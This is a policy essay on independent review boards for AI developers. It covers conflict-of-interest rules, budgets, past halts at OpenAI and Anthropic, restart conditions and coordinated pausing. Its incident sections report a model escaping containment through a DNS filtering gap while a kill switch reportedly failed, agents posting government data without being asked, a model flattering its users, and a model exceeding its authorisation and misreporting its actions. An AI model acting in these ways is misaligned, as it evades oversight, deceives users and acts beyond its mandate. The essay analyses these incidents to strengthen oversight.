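The board has done a lot within its remit. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Those figures don't show how many recommendations would have cost Meta much money.

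Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, want AI companies to set up similar bodies. They recommend irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. They also want members from around the world, published reasons, and a public response from the company to every decision or recommendation. *Tying Tech to the Mast*, by their colleague Suzanne Nossel (2026), also draws on her time at the board to assess what AI oversight would require. Yoshino and Lemos credit her with the criticism that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. By that standard, an AI board would need rules that someone outside the company can enforce.

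The board's members have an interest in this advice. The board would like to work with other companies, and some AI developers have privately said they are open to it, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, which summarises an Engadget report. Meta has so far declined to allow this. A board with several paying companies would depend less on any one of them, but it would also have a reason to seem agreeable while it was looking for new clients.

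### Choices for an AI board

Unlike the Gujarat plants, the company shouldn't appoint its own reviewers. A regulator could appoint them, but the government might then fill the review board with the company's opponents or its allies. It would be safer for independent trustees to keep a list of about 40 qualified people and fill each vacancy by drawing lots among those with the right expertise. The company could object to a name because of a specific conflict of interest, but couldn't suggest a replacement. A regulator, a scientific academy and a consumer organisation could each choose one trustee, so that no one side controls them.

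Every large developer could pay into a common pool, with its share fixed before anyone knows which models will have problems. Member firms already fund FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar for AI. Until then, a single company could pay into an irrevocable trust that funds its own review board.

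AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors the developer chooses. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would lose its own money, so it has a good reason to review the model carefully. This should work best for harms that are common enough to price and worst for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it has and might go bankrupt whether the damage was $50 billion or $5 trillion.

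Members should probably serve a single three-year term, with a third of them leaving each year. A renewable term gives members a reason to please whoever renews it. Anthropic's trust has this weakness, though its trustees choose their own successors. Single terms waste experience, because members would leave just as they had learned the job, but former members could stay on for a few months as non-voting advisers.

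A ban on shares needs to cover every major AI developer, since a halt at one company may help its rivals. It could allow broad index funds because, although many hold a lot of technology stock, one model's release would barely change the value of a member's savings. Former employees of a private company may own shares that they can't easily sell. The company could buy back those shares before the appointment, at a price set by an independent valuer.

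Banning reviewers from later taking jobs at AI companies is harder. California, where many of these companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from working where they like, so a lasting ban may need a new law. It would also be unfair to stop reviewers from earning a living without compensating them.

Reviewers also need protection from lawsuits. A halt could reduce a company's value by billions, and a shareholder might sue the people who recommended it. Even a lawsuit with no chance of succeeding could ruin a reviewer who had to pay for a lawyer. The board's fund should cover legal costs for any decision made in good faith, and the company shouldn't control the reviewers' insurance.

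The company also shouldn't be able to dismiss the board's staff. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that teams working for the public good inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

### Finding people who qualify

These rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Most of them learned what they know at an AI company, work with one now or may want to join one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. His experience is a reason to want him as a reviewer, but it would also lead some people to doubt his impartiality.

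Outside reviewers need this kind of expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of confidential information. A board of complete outsiders might be independent and still miss the problem, because members who couldn't tell whether a test was any good would have to rely on the company's explanation.

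The same firms in Gujarat became more honest when their incentives changed, which suggests that a board should worry more about what a reviewer stands to gain now than about where the reviewer used to work. Someone who left OpenAI three years ago, has sold their shares and can't return for two years after serving has little reason to favour the company. Old loyalties or grudges may remain, so former staff shouldn't make up a majority.

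A nine-member board could include three people who have worked at a frontier developer and six who haven't. The six might come from computer security, medicine, statistics, aviation safety or consumer protection. Current employees of other AI companies could answer the board's questions in an open session but would leave before the board deliberates, as a drug trial's sponsor does.

Finding suitable reviewers may be less difficult than it sounds. Transluce's *Governance* page lists a September 2026 open letter on embedding evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations. Many of them may be unsuitable or unwilling, but the board needs only nine members and a small staff.

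Young technical experts are the hardest to recruit, because two years away from the leading companies could damage their careers. The board can offer them good pay and let them publish research. It can also hire people near the end of their careers, who have less to gain from another job. If the board still can't find enough qualified people, it would be better to accept a member who has a small, publicly disclosed conflict of interest with a company, and doesn't vote on that company's models, than to have no one who understands the model under review.

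### A model conflict-of-interest clause

A board could put the following in its charter. The numbers are illustrations.

1. This clause covers board members, staff and outside evaluators, together with their partners and dependent children. "Developer" means any company that trains frontier AI models.
2. Nobody covered may own a developer's shares, options or debt, or bet on a fall in their price. Broad index funds are allowed.
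3. Members and staff may not receive income from a developer while they serve, and must have received none for the previous two years. No developer may fund a member's own research group or provide more than 5% of the income of the member's institute.
4. Members and staff may not discuss a job with a developer while they serve, or work for one for two years afterwards. The board pays them half their former pay during those two years.
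5. Nobody covered may receive income that depends on a halt, including fees from people who are suing a developer. Members must disclose any organisation that pays them and campaigns for or against AI releases.
6. Everyone covered declares their interests each year and reports changes within five working days. The board publishes the members' declarations.
7. If someone questions a member's independence, the other members decide before they see the results of the review. The company may object but has no vote.
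8. A member who refuses an offer from a developer and reports it may continue to vote.
9. The trustees may remove a member only for breaking this clause, leaking secrets, being unable to serve or missing half the meetings in a year. They may never remove anyone because of a vote.
10. If a member has broken this clause, the others vote again without that member. A halt stays in force until they do.

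Without the eighth rule, a company could offer a research grant to its strongest critic on the board and then demand that the critic step aside because of the offer.

Under these rules, the chair of the VIGOR board would have had to sell his family's shares before the first meeting and turn down the consulting contract. Krumholz couldn't have joined while lawyers suing Merck were paying him. Either could still have given evidence to the board.

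The clause would be harder on evaluators that get much of their income from AI companies. The common pool would have to replace that income, or few evaluators could afford to qualify.

### A yearly budget

The table estimates the cost of one board that oversees one company with four major releases a year. The company provides free access to its models. The pay rates are assumptions, chosen to attract good people without matching the highest salaries at AI companies.

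| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | Eight work 60 days and the chair 120, at $2,500 a day | $1.50 million |
| Technical staff | Six, at $600,000 each with benefits | $3.60 million |
| Other staff | A secretary, a lawyer and an administrator, at $250,000 each | $0.75 million |
| Outside evaluators | Five people for 30 days per release, at $3,000 a day | $1.80 million |
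| Repeat tests | A second team reruns 20% of the evaluators' work | $0.36 million |
| Computing for tests | $500,000 per release | $2.00 million |
| Legal costs and insurance | A fixed sum | $1.00 million |
| Pay after leaving | Six former members at $75,000 and two former technical staff at $300,000 | $1.05 million |
| Investigating incidents | A reserve | $2.00 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.06 million** |

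The figure for pay after leaving assumes that three members and one technical expert leave each year and receive half pay for two years, so six former members and two former experts are receiving it at any time.

The total depends most on staff pay and the number of releases. If the board had to pay its technical experts $1.5 million each, it would need about $20 million a year. With 12 major releases instead of four, extra testing alone would raise the original figure to about $22 million. A smaller company could share a board with others.

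The cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Anthropic's payments under existing contracts in one year are roughly 5,000 times the cost of this board.

The timing of the payments matters more than their size. The company could put three years of funding, about $42 million, into an irrevocable trust before the board's first review, and top it up every year. If the company stopped paying after a halt, the board would still have enough to operate for at least two more years.

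## Carrying out a halt and deciding when to resume

Even if a well-funded, independent board recommends a halt and the company agrees, somebody still has to switch the model off, help the customers who rely on it, find out what went wrong and decide when the model can come back. AI companies have stopped their own work several times since 2025. The table covers five of these halts, and in each case the company made the decision itself.

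| Halt | What stopped | Trigger | Public evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o, already in use | The model flattered its users | OpenAI's account a few days later | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | General release of its Mythos-class models | The models' hacking skills | Anthropic's description of the risk | Release with new safeguards |
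| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model reached the internet | An incident report | OpenAI resumed after 11 days, with internet access barred |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about its honesty and respect for limits | A short statement | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of training for its next model | No incident; the company wanted a higher standard | An essay by its chief executive | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

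### Withdrawing a model from its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI said afterwards that the update had done well in its tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. It promised to let such problems block future launches even when the scores looked good.

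This halt was relatively easy because the fault was obvious and OpenAI had a working older version to restore. Withdrawing a model that people are attached to is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI didn't make that change for safety reasons, but users could put the same pressure on a company that had withdrawn a dangerous model.

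### Holding back a release

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them to the general public until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had been waiting for stronger safeguards, and that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

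The public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model answers instead when a user asks about certain risky topics. The company set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This halt had a clear purpose, because defenders could use the models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the models, so the four-month wait took up roughly half of its lead in this skill. The halt also ended for a reason connected to its cause. But Amodei gave this account months after the release, while answering a critic. If Anthropic had published a standard for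 the safeguards in February, that would have been better evidence that it was waiting for something specific.

OpenAI gave less detail when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to do something it isn't authorised to do.

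OpenAI was concerned about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately told them what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision to halt, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

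OpenAI's September statement had given no pass mark, so when the company later released GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders had no standard to check it against. To make a convincing case for GPT-6.2, OpenAI would have had to compare it with GPT-6.1 on the tests GPT-6.1 did badly on, and then on new tests that nobody had used in training. Barez, too, wanted evidence that an improvement on the failed tests "holds beyond those tests".

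### Pausing training

OpenAI paused training after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the kill switch failed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the model's internet access as limited and the gap as a configuration error.

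The public heard about the pause on 25 September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, after one in July that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

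OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company apparently didn't announce this until 23 October. By then it had tightened its security controls and barred internet access while training frontier models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. Barring internet access was a sensible response to this fault. But for three weeks outsiders didn't know that training had restarted, so they couldn't question whether the fix was good enough.

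Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. It did so because the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, Amodei wrote, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

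News reports disagree about whether Anthropic also paused releases. Eadicicco reported for CNN that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) listed "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary steps, but the phrase no longer appears in the updated story, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in releases in its headline but a delay in training in its text. Amodei's paragraph on the delay mentions only pretraining. The training delay is therefore certain, but a separate pause in releases is doubtful. A model that starts training six weeks late will probably also come out late, which may be all that some reporters meant.

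Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, because Amodei is referring to Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland to overall progress. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

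One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. An outsider would need the original schedule and the computing records to rule this out, and an embedded evaluator could check both. There is some evidence of real effort, as Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

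Anthropic's separate commitment to a 14-day waiting period covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company may still use a new model for other work, such as safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits will add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland thinks keeping up the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks, but he sees some value in practising the technique.

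Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a broader criticism of the companies' pauses in September. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Why a halt needs restart conditions

Restart conditions are what a company must show before a halt ends. OpenAI's promise to wait until it was "confident" hardly counts as one, because nobody else could tell when it had become confident. A date is also a poor substitute, because Anthropic's security may not have improved by January.

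A halt is likely to end under pressure if nobody has written down the conditions for resuming. The problems it causes are obvious and grow every day, as computers stand idle, customers complain and rivals launch new models, while nobody sees the harm it prevents. When people who want to resume ask what the company is still waiting for, those defending the halt have no good answer. Without written conditions, a halt can also go on too long, because opponents of the model can keep asking for one more test.

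None of the five halts clearly collapsed in this way. But each was short or affected a single product, and the companies chose them freely. A six-month halt that a board imposed on an unwilling company would face much more pressure.

Good conditions for resuming require the company to show that it knows what caused the fault, that the fix works in situations the engineers didn't prepare for, and that its monitors would catch the fault if it happened again. After the September escape, for example, OpenAI could have committed to a drill in which staff started a harmless unauthorised connection and checked that the kill switch cut it off.

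The conditions also need to limit retesting. In the earlier example, the hacking model's filters let through 31 answers with attack code in 1,000 requests, when the limit was 20. Suppose the engineers improve the filters slightly, so that they let through 25 on average. That is still too many, but in about 18% of tests of 1,000 requests, the filters will let through 20 or fewer. If the company can repeat the test whenever it likes, it has a better than 60% chance of passing within five attempts, without improving the filters any further.

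These filters would pass a single test of 5,000 requests, with the same 2% limit, only about 1% of the time. The board should therefore require one large test with new jailbreaks, and allow another attempt only after the company changes the filters.

### A procedure for the halt

Suppose the AI agent that deletes customers' records reaches its limit on a Tuesday afternoon, and the board confirms the halt. The company and the board could then follow these steps. The time limits are only examples.

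1. Within an hour, the company stops accepting new customers and new tasks. Staff finish or undo the tasks already running, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a firm's accounts could do more damage than one that finishes.
2. On the same day, customers get the previous version of the agent if it is safe, and a person to call if it isn't.
3. Before anyone repairs anything, staff save a copy of the model, its instructions, its filters and its logs, and switch off automatic deletion.
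4. Within 24 hours, the company tells the regulator, the firms that host or resell the agent, and everyone whose records it may have deleted. It gives other developers enough detail to check for the same fault.
5. Within three days, the company publishes what it has stopped and why.
6. Within 14 days, investigators who didn't build the agent report on the cause and on why nobody caught it earlier. An outside evaluator works with them.
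7. Within a week of that report, the board adds specific restart conditions to the general ones that it wrote before launch. It can relax a condition later only if it publishes its reasons.
8. When the company believes it has met the conditions, it publishes the evidence. The board votes at least five working days later.
9. The agent returns to a smaller group than before, and the board starts a new count of incidents.
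10. If the halt lasts 90 days, the board must either set a new date for a decision or recommend permanent withdrawal.

The third step comes before any repair because engineers naturally want to fix a fault as soon as they find it, as OpenAI did when it patched its crashed server shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. A patch can remove the symptom, and sometimes the evidence, before anyone understands what the model was trying to do.

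Customers need different kinds of protection. A business may only need an older version and some notice. A teenager who relies on a companion chatbot needs a gradual ending and a person to talk to, unless the chatbot is endangering them. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, in which a weaker model takes over only the risky topics, suggests a useful middle course. But the company has to keep the weaker model running and test the switch in advance.

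The saved logs may contain private conversations. Only the investigators should be able to read them, and the company should delete them when the case closes.

Halting a training run is simpler because it doesn't affect customers, but the investigators still need to check any code that an earlier copy of the model wrote for staff.

### Getting rivals to stop too

One company's halt does little good if another company is about to release a similar model. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which has five steps:

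1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Schuett explained coordinated pausing in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had called for a single six-month pause. Under coordinated pausing, developers would stop only after a failed test, the length of each pause would depend on the problem, and there might be many pauses. Schuett thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of reliable tests, which is still a serious problem.

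Competition law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products reduce supply, as a cartel does to keep prices high. Schuett thought an agreement between AI companies to pause would probably be illegal. He preferred that each company sign its own contract with the same auditor, requiring it to pause when the auditor reports a failed test. This seems safer, but a court might still treat matching contracts as one agreement if each company signed only because the others did. The companies could ask the competition authorities for their view beforehand. A law requiring the pause would be better still, because the companies would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

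Companies also have a reason to cheat. Suppose two companies each score 3 when both pause, and 1 when both carry on. If only one pauses, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. In a single round, each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

Repeated rounds can change this, because a company that gets caught will find that nobody pauses with it again. It will then score 1 in every later round instead of 3. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another one, and q the chance that an auditor catches a company that secretly carries on. Pausing honestly is the better choice when

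w > 1/(1 + 2q).

The value of w has to be above one-third if the auditor catches every cheat, and above two-thirds if it catches only one in four. Good auditing therefore makes cooperation much easier, and an embedded evaluator who can see how a company uses its computers would help. But a company that expects the next model to decide the race will think that w is close to zero. However good the auditing is, only a penalty large enough to outweigh winning would deter that company from cheating.

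The escape of OpenAI's model in September shows that the third step needs adjusting. The model got out partly because OpenAI's own filters had a gap that other companies' filters may not have had. Making all the companies pause for 11 days would have been wasteful. It would be better to give each company 48 hours to run the same test on its own systems, and require a pause only from those that fail or don't finish in time.

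If coordination fails, a company could still stop alone. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The comment argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have roughly an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does.

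This leaves out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be better if it had more than a 57% chance of causing a general slowdown, because 0.95 × 0.57 + 0.60 × 0.43 is about 0.80. The answer depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If Anthropic's chance of success were 65% instead of 80%, a 14% chance of persuading the others would be enough. A company is a poor judge of how much safer it is, since nearly every developer believes it is more careful than the rest.

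Chinese companies would be especially hard to bring into a pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's position is that a meaningful pause requires well-resourced laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions. The analysis also treats the company's safety campaign as a way to strengthen its market position. If many people in China share this view, a pause proposed by an American company will look like a trick to them, so governments would probably have to negotiate the pause and find ways to verify it.

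### What delay costs

A halt also delays whatever good the model would do. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, delaying a cure by six weeks means nearly 70,000 more deaths.

But a six-week halt at one company rarely delays a cure by six weeks. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay will slow overall progress by two or three days, and medical research slows by the same amount, the figure falls to about 4,000, which is still a lot of people. The delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so most of its value must come from the security and alignment work that staff do in the meantime.

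The company bears some of the cost too, though perhaps less than it fears. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so the announcement evidently didn't cause a panic. The rise doesn't show that investors like halts, because they may have been reacting to other news. Nolan, for example, mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

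When a company holds back a finished model, people lose only the added benefit of that model over the one they already have. Suppose a new medical model would save ten more lives a week than the current one, but testers find a fault with a 20% chance of killing 500 people. Six weeks of work would cut that chance to 2%. The delay would mean 60 fewer lives saved but would prevent 90 deaths on average (18% of 500), so the company should wait.

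Suppose another six weeks would cut the chance of the fault from 2% to 1%. The delay would save five lives on average but lead to another 60 deaths, so the company should release the model. Restart conditions should therefore require an acceptable level of risk, because waiting for zero risk can kill more people than the fault would. Giving the model early to the hospitals that can best supervise it would further reduce deaths from the delay. Anthropic similarly let cyber defenders use Mythos first.

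A larger possible harm can reverse the answer. If the same fault could kill a million people, cutting its chance from 2% to 1% would save 10,000 lives on average, which would easily justify waiting the second six weeks.
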